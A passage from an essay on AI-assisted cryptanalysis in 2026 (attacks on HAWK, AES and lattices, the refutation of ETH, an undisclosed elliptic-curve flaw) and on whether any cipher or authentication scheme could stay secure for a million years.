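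The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's published program ran in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If each step took equally long, the older attack would have needed about 28,000 years on the same server. Larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the original level of security, but compact keys and signatures were much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News reported that HAWK was still a candidate in NIST's process when Anthropic published the attack.

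The attack on seven-round AES described in section 2 was a smaller step and remains impractical. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker stores an enormous table of partly finished calculations and then looks for matches from the other end of the cipher. The best earlier version had to try 256 values of one unknown before each look-up. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The new fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but Claude found other savings to make up for this. The overall gain of 200 to 800 times is like shortening the key by eight to ten bits, compared with 26 bits for HAWK-256.

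Other ciphers did worse. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Claude found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Claude also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. Its attacks on the hash function SHA-1 and the stream cipher Salsa20 improved on earlier ones by less than a factor of ten. According to Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), models tested on a new set of problems also discovered a design flaw in the cipher SpoC and an error in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme.

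The results so far fit Schneier's view that public-key schemes give an attacker more mathematics to use. The full versions of the well-studied symmetric ciphers all withstood attack, while HAWK, a public-key scheme, lost half its effective key length. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from a single summer, the models improved a great deal in the following months, and nobody has published an equally determined attempt on full AES.

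Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic therefore expects people to become the bottleneck in academic cryptography. An organisation that relies on human experts to judge each reported flaw could take weeks to confirm a serious one.

### The lattice papers

In April 2024 Yilei Chen alarmed cryptographers by posting what looked like a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. It failed at the ninth step, where, according to Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), Chen believed that a wave function was periodic "when in fact it was not".

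On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with machine-checked proofs, by an unreleased version of Claude. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes new quantum attacks on the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several cryptographers, who then formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which is independent of Anthropic. Wheatley (2026), in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability*, lists Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins among its members.

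The new attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means its running time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each structured block. That is far slower growth than the exponential 2^n, but a running time that grows slowly can still be enormous if it starts high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(16 log n), using logarithms to base 2. At n = 256, the old attack is faster, taking 2^256 steps against 2^1024. At n = 2,048, the new attack is faster, and at n = 65,536 it takes 2^4096 steps against 2^65,536.

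ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The older attacks, which ignore the structure, need far fewer operations, but still far more than anyone can perform. The speed-up applies when the blocks get larger, whereas the standards reach their higher security levels by using more blocks.

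Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because he thought a rushed change of keys or algorithms was more likely to expose their data than the new attack was. That is sensible advice for a company, but the result matters more to somebody planning over centuries, because CIRG also expects researchers to improve the attack soon and regards its effect on practical systems as an open question. Until 30 November, people trusted the structured lattices mainly because nobody had found a way to use the structure. Somebody now has, although the attack requires an absurd amount of computation.

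The same group saw good news in the papers. Anthropic had searched every mainstream lattice scheme for better attacks using ordinary computers, and unstructured lattices for better quantum attacks, and had found none. (Separately, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does lead to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers.) Some of the papers' findings also strengthened the theoretical basis for encryption with unstructured lattices.

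A regime that cared about permanence above all could therefore give up the structure and accept slower, bulkier cryptography. FrodoKEM, a scheme built on unstructured lattices, has a published key of 9,616 bytes in its smallest version, against 800 bytes for ML-KEM. The larger key would be a nuisance for a busy website but hardly a burden for a world government. Vaikuntanathan similarly complained that researchers in his own field had often preferred efficiency to cautious assumptions. Much of the apparent fragility of modern cryptography comes from trying to save time and bandwidth, which people who want lock-in wouldn't have to do.

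### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The lattice papers did not prompt this advice. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently ...". British officials confirmed the existence of a discovery that had not been made public and said it posed no immediate threat.

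Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had separately found flaws in widely used internet cryptography while testing models it had not yet released. The companies said that the flaws are in the mathematics itself, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not publish their methods.

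Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected schemes. Johnson points out that they also haven't said whether the discoveries break any scheme outright or only weaken the assumptions behind it. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai also quotes, reasoned that the attack must work on ordinary computers, since a quantum algorithm would be urgent only if quantum computers had also improved greatly, and the NSA mentioned no such progress. He thought that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected both elliptic curves and RSA.

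The *New York Times* gave the most specific account on 7 December, reporting that the models had found a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises the story. The newspaper's sources said that an attacker could exploit the flaw without a quantum computer, but that it affects only a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. They also said that Anthropic had known about it since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November. This differs slightly from the companies' joint statement, which describes separate discoveries. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI knew there was something to find and then worked it out alone.

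If the report is right, digital signatures are at greater risk than encrypted messages. Martin estimates that about 70 percent of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM. Browsers typically combine it with an older algorithm, usually an elliptic-curve one, in case somebody finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. A flaw in the curve would weaken that backup, but an eavesdropper would still have to break ML-KEM. Most signatures have no such second layer. Ryan explains that engineers have been slower to adopt the new signature schemes because it seemed more urgent to protect messages that an enemy could record now and decrypt later.

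That order of priorities made sense while the only expected attacker was a future quantum computer, which can't forge a signature in the past. It would be the wrong order for a regime that depends on signed commands, and it becomes risky for everyone if an attack that runs on ordinary computers could appear without warning. Suppose the ten million robot soldiers of section 1 check their orders with an elliptic-curve signature. The high command can safely send them a new scheme, signed with the old one, only while the old signatures can't be forged. Once an enemy can forge them, it can send the soldiers a replacement scheme of its own.

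### Flaws that had always been there

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses they had found "have always existed". The symmetry in HAWK's lattice was likewise there when its designers submitted the scheme. A mathematical scheme does not weaken with age, but people can learn more about its weaknesses.

This makes the case for permanent security stronger than the record of broken ciphers suggests. Any one scheme has a fixed set of flaws, so a regime could have its strongest AI systems search for them before relying on the scheme, and keep only the schemes that survive. In 2026 AI models found some flaws that people had missed, and on this view the schemes that withstood them deserve more trust than before. CIRG wants the AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort the companies spent on each, which would make that trust easier to measure.

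The argument is sound, but it depends on knowing how good the search was, and Anthropic's own account shows how misleading a failed search can be. Claude's first runs on AES ended with the message that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. A researcher who wasn't an expert in cryptography told it to keep looking for new ideas, and it found one within days. In the work on HAWK, two copies of the model examined the idea that eventually succeeded, and the first rejected it as infeasible. If the project had stopped there, its report would have added to the evidence that HAWK was secure.

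Elliptic curves are the harder case for the optimist, since thousands of able people had a strong motive to attack them. Laplace's rule, applied in 2025 to their 40 years without a general break, would have given them an even chance of lasting another 41. Section 2 treated that kind of estimate as far too crude for AES, and it is crude here too. But anyone who dismissed it in 2025 because experts understood elliptic curves so well would now look overconfident if the *Times* is right and the flaw proves practical.

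It also matters who finds a flaw first. In this case the discoverers told the government, and by the newspaper's account at least a month passed before the public heard. During that time people went on signing software and payments as usual, and they could not have told from the signatures that the scheme was weaker than they thought. An enemy who had made the same discovery in October would have had no reason to warn anyone in December. Even a regime that tests its ciphers thoroughly may not know whether an outsider has tested them more thoroughly.

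## Can any cipher be shown to be unbreakable?

An attacker who doesn't have a key can guess it, or look for a pattern in the cipher that makes guessing unnecessary. Physics comes close to ruling out guessing for good. But nobody has ever ruled out a useful pattern in a cipher that protects long messages with a short key. (The one-time pad, whose key is as long as the message, is a different case, which section 5 describes.)

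### The energy needed to guess a key

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy a computer needs to erase information. A memory cell holding one bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it resets it to the same state regardless of which one it was in. This lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the cell must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of its surroundings in kelvin.

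An ordinary counter that steps through the keys erases at least one bit each time it overwrites one key with the next. Empty space is at about 2.7 kelvin, and cooling a computer below that would take more energy than it saved. At this temperature each erasure takes at least 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, so counting through all the values of a 256-bit key, without testing any of them, takes about 3 × 10^54 joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^40 joules in a million years. To get enough energy in that time, an attacker would have to capture all the light from 250 trillion Suns, and our galaxy has only a few hundred billion stars.

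A 128-bit key offers much less protection. Counting through its values at Landauer's limit would take about 10^16 joules, which a large power station generates in about four months. Real computers use far more energy than that, but an attacker could spread the search over a million years. In 2025 the world's Bitcoin miners computed roughly 10^21 hashes a second. A machine that tested keys at about 5,000 times that rate would cover half of all 128-bit keys in a million years.

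Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping its intermediate results and then running the calculation backwards to clear them. If it ran slowly enough, such a reversible computer could use arbitrarily little energy per step. Nobody has built a large one, but anyone planning security for a million years can't rule it out.

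A cipher can use a longer key. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, reversible or not. A 512-bit key has about 10^154 possible values, far more than that limit. AES has no 512-bit version, but Threefish, which Schneier helped design, accepts 512-bit keys.

### Grover's algorithm

In 1996, Lov Grover of Bell Labs discovered a cleverer way for quantum computers to guess. A quantum computer gives each possibility a number called an amplitude, which can be negative. The chance of reading out a possibility is the square of its amplitude.

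Suppose there are four keys. The machine starts with an amplitude of 1/2 on each, so each has a 1 in 4 chance of being read out. It tests all four in one pass and flips the sign of the right key's amplitude, making it −1/2. The average amplitude is now 1/4. The machine then replaces each amplitude with twice the average minus its old value. The three wrong keys go to 0 and the right one goes to 1, so the machine is certain to read out the right key after a single test.

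With N keys, each key's amplitude starts at 1/√N, and each round adds about 2/√N to the correct key's amplitude. The search takes about (π/4)√N rounds. For a million keys, that is about 785 rounds, while an ordinary computer would need 500,000 tests on average.

No quantum computer can do much better than Grover's algorithm by guessing alone. Bennett and three colleagues proved this before Grover found his algorithm. In a search where none of the N keys is right, the keys' squared amplitudes add up to 1, so a typical key has an amplitude of about 1/√N at each test. If that key were the right one, each test could change the machine's state only by an amount proportional to this small amplitude. It therefore takes on the order of √N tests for the total change to become detectable.

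This proof needs no hardness assumption, which is rare in cryptography, but it covers only an attacker who learns nothing except whether each key is right. Shor's algorithm is so much faster because RSA gives it a repeating pattern to find. In November 2026 an AI proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The result makes the role of patterns clearer by ruling out enormous quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about huge collections of random bits (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

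Grover's algorithm also gains little from extra machines. If 100 ordinary computers divide the keys between them, they finish 100 times sooner. If 100 quantum computers do the same, they finish only 10 times sooner, because the speedup is the square root of the number of machines. Even at a generous speed of a million keys a second, tested one after another, a quantum computer would need about 460,000 years to find a 128-bit key. Finishing in one year would take 210 billion such machines.

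A 128-bit key is secure enough for most users, but one of these machines could find it over millions of years. Doubling the key length to 256 bits solves the problem. Finding the key within a million years would then take about 7 × 10^37 of them, which would together weigh 36 million times as much as the Sun if each weighed a kilogram.

### What a security reduction proves

Any regime that can use long keys is therefore safe from guessing. To guard against attacks that exploit patterns, cryptographers use a security reduction, a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some famous problem.

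Michael Rabin gave an early example in 1979. In his scheme, the public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. The sender encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N. Suppose a box could read such messages by finding a square root of any remainder that has one. Its owner could use it to factor N. With N = 21 again, the owner picks a number, say 4, squares it to get 16, and gives 16 to the box. The numbers 4, 10, 11 and 17 all have squares that leave 16 when divided by 21. If the box returns 10, the owner subtracts 4 to get 6. The largest number that divides both 6 and 21 is 3, a factor of 21. Getting 11 also reveals a factor. If the box returns 4 or 17, the owner tries again with another number. The box receives the same 16 whichever of the four roots the owner picked, so each attempt has an even chance of success.

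Reading messages encrypted with Rabin's cipher is at least as hard as factoring its public modulus, N. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and it would not be hard for anyone with a large quantum computer.

Rabin's proof is correct, but it also assumes that the attacker only eavesdrops. An attacker who can persuade the owner to decrypt messages of the attacker's choice can use the answers to factor N, just as the proof uses the box's answers.

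A more rigorous proof can come with a worse assumption. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of HAWK, the signature scheme that Claude weakened in July. In 2022 the secrecy of HAWK's key rested on a fairly general lattice problem. By 2025 the designers had made the proofs more rigorous, but the key's secrecy now rested on a more specific version of the problem, in one particular number system. The proof that nobody could forge signatures had also needed a separate assumption. Claude's attack didn't invalidate the proofs, because it made progress on the lattice problem that they assumed was hard.

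Reductions are still useful. Everyone who tries to factor large numbers is also testing Rabin's scheme, so the scheme gets centuries of scrutiny that it would never have attracted by itself. But a fast factoring method would simultaneously break every scheme that relies on factoring. AES has no such reduction, so people rely on the record of failed attacks in section 2.

### One-way functions

Cryptographers would like to base everything on the weakest assumption that could work, that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows a quick way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Formally, a computer can calculate a one-way function f(x) in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. But for any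 polynomial-time method that is given f(x) for a random x, the chance of finding an input with the same output shrinks faster than 1 over any power of n.

Between the 1980s and 1999, theorists proved that one-way functions are enough to build symmetric ciphers and digital signatures. Conversely, if secure symmetric ciphers with short keys exist, so do one-way functions.

The best-known signatures rely on number theory, but Leslie Lamport found a much simpler kind in the 1970s. To prepare to sign a single yes or no, a commander picks two random strings, one for each answer, and publishes f of both. To sign "yes", the commander reveals the "yes" string, and anyone can apply f and compare. A forger trying to sign "no" would have to reverse f. Signing a 256-bit hash takes 256 such pairs, and each pair can be used only once, but later designers found ways to manage many pairs under one short public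 key. NIST published a standard of this type, SLH-DSA, in August 2024. Its shortest signatures are 7,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA.

A regime depends more on signed orders than on secrecy. It could authenticate every order using only a good hash function, with no lattices or elliptic curves for a mathematician to exploit.

### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One can easily check a key by decrypting a message with it and looking at the result. If P equalled NP, finding the key would also take polynomial time, and one-way functions could not exist. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

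A proof that P ≠ NP would still not give anyone a secure cipher. P ≠ NP means that, for some problems in NP, every fast method fails on at least some cases. A cipher is secure only if nearly every key is hard to find. A method that found 99.9 percent of all keys in a second would break the cipher and still be consistent with P ≠ NP. The Merkle–Hellman scheme in section 2 failed in this way. The hardest cases of its puzzle are as hard as anything in NP, but the scheme produced only easy cases in disguise.

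P ≠ NP also concerns how effort grows as problems get larger, while a real cipher has a fixed size. Suppose somebody proved that breaking a certain family of ciphers takes at least 2^(n/1000) steps for an n-bit key. That is exponential growth, but for a 256-bit key it guarantees only that the attacker needs at least 1.2 steps. Conversely, if P = NP but the fastest method took n^100 steps, breaking a 256-bit key would take 2^800 steps, so the cipher could stay in use unchanged.

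### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, all consistent with what mathematicians had proved. Mathematicians still can't rule out any of them.

| World | What is true there | Symmetric ciphers and signatures | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | No | No |
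| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but almost never come up by chance | No | No |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are common, but there are no one-way functions | No | No |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Yes | Yes |

Pessiland is the oddest of Impagliazzo's worlds. He explained them through a teacher who wants to give the young mathematician Gauss a problem that Gauss can't solve. In Pessiland the teacher can easily find such problems but can never produce one together with its answer, so he can't embarrass Gauss by revealing the solution. A cipher needs problems made together with their answers, because the owner of a key has to know the answer that everyone else finds hard to work out.

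Most cryptographers act as if they lived in Cryptomania, but AI's findings about HAWK, structured lattices and elliptic curves in 2026 gave them some reason for doubt. Two days before the lattice papers appeared, Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that he saw no reason lattices should be immune to new mathematics. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, also thinks AI might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption. Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is more optimistic. He thinks AI is getting good at breaking ciphers at an ideal time, while the world is choosing new ones, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in Minicrypt.

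Minicrypt would cause problems for internet shops, which have to agree on secret keys with strangers over an open line, but it would hardly affect a dominant institution. The institution could load a separate 256-bit key into each of its ten million robot soldiers at the factory, and its own copy of all those keys would take up only 320 megabytes. An attacker who stole one soldier's key could read and forge only that soldier's messages. Orders to the whole army could carry hash-based signatures. The case for permanent security would therefore survive the loss of all public-key encryption, but not the discovery that we live in Pessiland or worse.

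### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the field's most firmly held beliefs about hard problems. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment takes 2^n attempts. Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. A better method might then shrink the exponent by some factor, but the exponent would still grow in proportion to n.

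The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found a faster method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later, and both companies published computer-checked proofs. People soon found simpler arguments, including an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

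Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent is n multiplied by a constant and by log log n / √(log n). That fraction shrinks to zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the fraction would be 1.06 at n = 256, so the method would be slower than trying every possibility. The fraction would not fall to one half until n = 2^256.

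The true constants are much worse. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version of OpenAI's method amounts to plain exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no variant of the method will ever beat the programs people already use to solve such problems.

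The refutation implies that a family of ciphers, one for each key length, can't have security that grows exponentially with key length if the number of logic gates in the ciphers' circuits grows only in proportion to key length. An attacker can rewrite the search for a key of length n as a 3-SAT problem with roughly one variable for each gate. For any constant c > 0, the new method then finds the key in fewer than 2^(cn) steps when n is large enough. Designers can escape this particular method by letting the number of gates grow slightly faster than the key.

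The refutation doesn't weaken AES. Writing a 128-bit key search as a 3-SAT problem takes thousands of variables, so the attacker would start with a much larger problem than searching 2^128 keys. Fortnow makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, where the translation adds so many variables that the new method offers no advantage. The refutation also doesn't rule out one-way functions or any of Impagliazzo's five worlds. One-way functions only need to take longer than polynomial time to reverse, and the new 3-SAT method still takes far longer than that.

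Theorists have lost some supporting arguments, though. Quantum Zeitgeist, a news site, describes a paper by Pouria Fallahpour and three colleagues that linked the existence of one-way functions to ETH through "lossy reductions", which simplify a problem while keeping its key features. Any argument that uses this link to derive one-way functions from ETH now starts from a false premise. One-way functions may still exist, but showing that they do would take a different argument.

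The refutation also weakens the case for trusting anything only because experts have failed to break it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) printed a draft from two years earlier listing reasons to believe various problems are hard. One was that many people had tried and failed to solve them quickly, which the draft called "not mathematical evidence". It gave a more compelling reason to believe P ≠ NP: a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. AES has only the record of failed attempts, because breaking it would not solve any other famous problem. But ETH failed by a margin too small to matter for problems of any practical size, and a cipher that failed the same way would still be safe to use.

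### VP ≠ VNP

A month later, AI systems proved a result in the other direction, showing that a problem about the permanent of a square table of numbers is hard. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with minus signs in the determinant and only plus signs in the permanent. Computers calculate determinants quickly for large tables. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no one could calculate permanents with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. This conjecture is called VP ≠ VNP and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

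On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released computer-checked proofs. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof shows an n × n table needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it is tiny at ordinary sizes. If c were 1, a 256 × 256 table would need at least 65,536 operations, one for each number in the table, while the best known method takes roughly 2^256 operations.

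Even a much stronger bound of this type would not secure a cipher, because it limits only attackers who add and multiply. A real computer can also look at individual bits and decide what to do next. Fortnow illustrates the difference with two kinds of formula. One can test whether an algebraic formula is always zero by putting in random numbers, but the matching question for formulas made of "and" and "or" is as hard as anything in NP. VP ≠ VNP therefore does not imply even the corresponding statement about ordinary computers. It also concerns the hardest tables, not random ones, and calculating permanents is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so a cipher could be easy to break even if permanents were hard to calculate.

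The two results hardly changed expert opinion. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after ETH was refuted, and raising it to 96 percent after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

### What AI might settle

A proof that a particular cipher is secure would remove a whole class of risk from the calculation in section 1, because no later discovery could overturn it. The proof would have to show roughly that no circuit with fewer than 2^200 gates can find a random 256-bit key from messages encrypted with that key more than once in 2^50 attempts. This result would hold at a fixed size and for almost every key, so it would close both gaps left by P ≠ NP.

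Mathematicians are very far from proving such a theorem. In 2022 the best general lower bound for a specific, efficiently computable function was about 3.1 gates per bit of input, or roughly 800 gates for 256 bits. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified one obstacle in 1994. They showed that many lower-bound proofs work by finding an easily tested property that random functions have and functions with small circuits lack. Such a test would also distinguish a cipher's output from random data, which would break the cipher. So if strong ciphers exist, these "natural" proofs can't show that they are strong. Aaronson thinks the proofs of VP ≠ VNP avoid this obstacle because they end with diagonalisation, an old technique that builds something guaranteed to differ from every item on a list.

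Experts disagree about how soon AI might go further. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it tried and that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer. Even after the VP ≠ VNP result, he called P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson won't guess whether a proof of P ≠ NP will come next week or in a year. Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding its own proofs within five years. He is doubtful now because nobody has the necessary techniques yet, but a regime that lasted even a thousand years would have plenty of time to look for them.

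AI might instead show that one-way functions don't exist, by finding a practical way to reverse any function that is easy to compute. A regime could go beyond section 2's precaution of combining two schemes and combine ten ciphers with separate keys. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all ten failed would be 1 in 10 billion. But a general method for reversing functions would break all ten together, along with every hash-based signature. Aaronson's remaining 4 percent is a rough guide to that risk. It overstates the risk by including the possibility that P equals NP only through methods too slow to use, and understates it by leaving out Heuristica and Pessiland, which are dangerous even though P ≠ NP there.

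If one-way functions don't exist, weaker protection would probably fail too. Some researchers have hoped for "fine-grained" cryptography, which requires only that an attacker do much more work than the user, for example the square of the user's effort. *Fine-Grained Complexity in a World without Cryptography* (Alman, Huang and Yeo, 2025) shows that many of the problems proposed as a basis for it would be easy on average without one-way functions.

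AI's recent successes don't by themselves suggest that this will happen. Fortnow says we seem to be heading for "Optiland", where AI provides most of the benefits people once expected from P = NP, such as finding proofs and solving practical scheduling problems, while ciphers stay secure. This is plausible because practical problems usually contain patterns that a learning system can use, whereas the designers of a symmetric cipher try to leave none.

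It is also possible that a regime could use an unbreakable cipher for a million years without ever being able to prove that it was unbreakable. The theorem about 2^200 gates concerns a finite number of circuits, so it is either true or false, and in principle a computer could check them one by one. But there are far too many circuits to check, and even if the theorem is true, it might not have a proof short enough to write down.

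## What can be protected without assuming that any problem is hard?

Some methods would keep working even if P equalled NP and everyone had a fast way to solve every problem in NP. They offer information-theoretic security, which holds however much computing power an attacker has, because the data the attacker can intercept do not determine the secret. Most people don't use these methods because both sides need a supply of secret key before they start.

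### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a random key, as long as the message, that the sender and receiver use once and then destroy. Young's *A Perfect Cipher* credits its invention to Miller in 1882 and, independently, to Vernam and Mauborgne in 1917.

Suppose a commander wants to tell a garrison to HOLD, and the next four letters of their shared pad are XKQB. Counting A as 0 and Z as 25, the sender adds each letter of the message to the matching letter of the pad, subtracting 26 if the sum is more than 25. H is 7 and X is 23, which add up to 30, so the first letter sent is number 4, E. The whole message becomes EYBE, and the garrison subtracts XKQB in the same way to get HOLD back.

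An enemy with an unlimited computer could try all 456,976 four-letter keys. The key SKGA would turn EYBE into MOVE, ZNXA would turn it into FLEE, and every other four-letter string would also appear exactly once. Since all the keys were equally likely, these results give the enemy no new reason to prefer one message to another. If the enemy thought before the interception that there was a 70 percent chance the message would be HOLD, they should still think so afterwards.

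In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon called this perfect secrecy and proved that a cipher can achieve it only if there are at least as many keys as possible messages. Every message must remain possible after the enemy sees the ciphertext, so for each message some key must produce that ciphertext. These keys must all be different, because if one key turned two messages into the same ciphertext, the receiver couldn't tell which message was sent. A 256-bit key therefore can't give a long archive perfect secrecy, whatever cipher is used.

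Shannon also answered the objection that the enemy at least learns that somebody sent a message. The sender can include a "blank" among the possible messages and send it whenever there is nothing to say. A regime could do this by transmitting every second.

A one-time pad is no longer secure if anyone uses it twice. Subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages, from which codebreakers can often recover both. Soviet printers duplicated thousands of pad pages in 1942, and American codebreakers eventually read at least parts of about 3,000 messages.

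Shannon thought perfect systems suitable for "correspondence between the highest levels of command", but a one-time pad does not prevent forgery. An enemy who doesn't know the key but correctly guesses that EYBE means HOLD can add the difference between HOLD and MOVE and send JYLF instead. The garrison then subtracts the key, XKQB, and reads MOVE.

### Authenticating orders for a million years

Mark Wegman and Larry Carter solved the forgery problem in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). One common version of their method works like this:

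1. The sender and receiver share a secret number r, which they keep using, and a long list of secret random numbers, which they use once each.
2. The sender cuts the message into blocks and treats each block as a number. The sender multiplies the first block by r, the second by r², the third by r³ and so on, then adds up the results.
3. The sender adds the next unused number on the list. The total is the tag, which travels with the message.
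4. The receiver repeats the calculation, accepts the message if the tags match, and crosses that number off the list.

In a toy version, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. Let r be 7 and the next number on the list be 50. The order "garrison 12, go to depot 4" has two blocks, 12 and 4, so the total is 12 × 7 + 4 × 7² + 50 = 330, and the tag is the remainder, 27.

An enemy who wants to send the garrison to depot 5 needs a tag larger by r². The tag 27 doesn't help the enemy find r, because for each of the 101 possible values of r, exactly one number on the list would have produced 27. The enemy has to guess the new tag, and any guess is right for at most two values of r, since a quadratic equation has at most two solutions here. The forgery therefore has at most a 2 in 101 chance of succeeding.

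Real systems use 128-bit numbers. Bernstein's *Stronger Security Bounds for Wegman-Carter-Shoup Authenticators* gives an upper bound of LD/2^128 on the chance that any forgery succeeds, where L is the number of 16-byte blocks in the longest message and D is the number of forgeries the enemy attempts.

A regime that sends one command a second for a million years sends about 3 × 10^13 commands. Each command uses 16 bytes of fresh key, so the key totals roughly 500 terabytes, which fits on 17 hard disks of 30 terabytes. If commands are up to a megabyte long, L is 2^16. With one attempted forgery per command, the chance that any forgery succeeds in the million years is about 2^-67, or 1 in 160 billion billion. If an enemy made a billion attempts every second, the chance of any success over the same period would be about 6 in a trillion.

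Keeping the commands secret as well requires more key. One-time pads for orders of 100 bytes each would need about 3 petabytes, and pads for a megabyte every second would need 33 exabytes. As discussed in section 1, a regime might be able to tolerate enemies reading its orders, in which case it would need only the 17 disks.

Wegman and Carter's argument for reusing r had a gap. They reasoned that the one-time numbers hide r perfectly, but the enemy also learns something whenever the receiver rejects a forgery, as Portmann (2012) pointed out in *Key recycling in authentication*. In the toy version, each failed guess rules out up to two values of r, so an enemy who kept trying might know r after about 50 failures. Portmann proved that this leak makes little difference. If the enemy's chance of success in one attempt is at most ε, then the chance of success over n rounds is at most nε, and the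 best possible attack achieves exactly that. On the million-year schedule, all the failures together would rule out at most about 2^61 of the 2^128 values of r.

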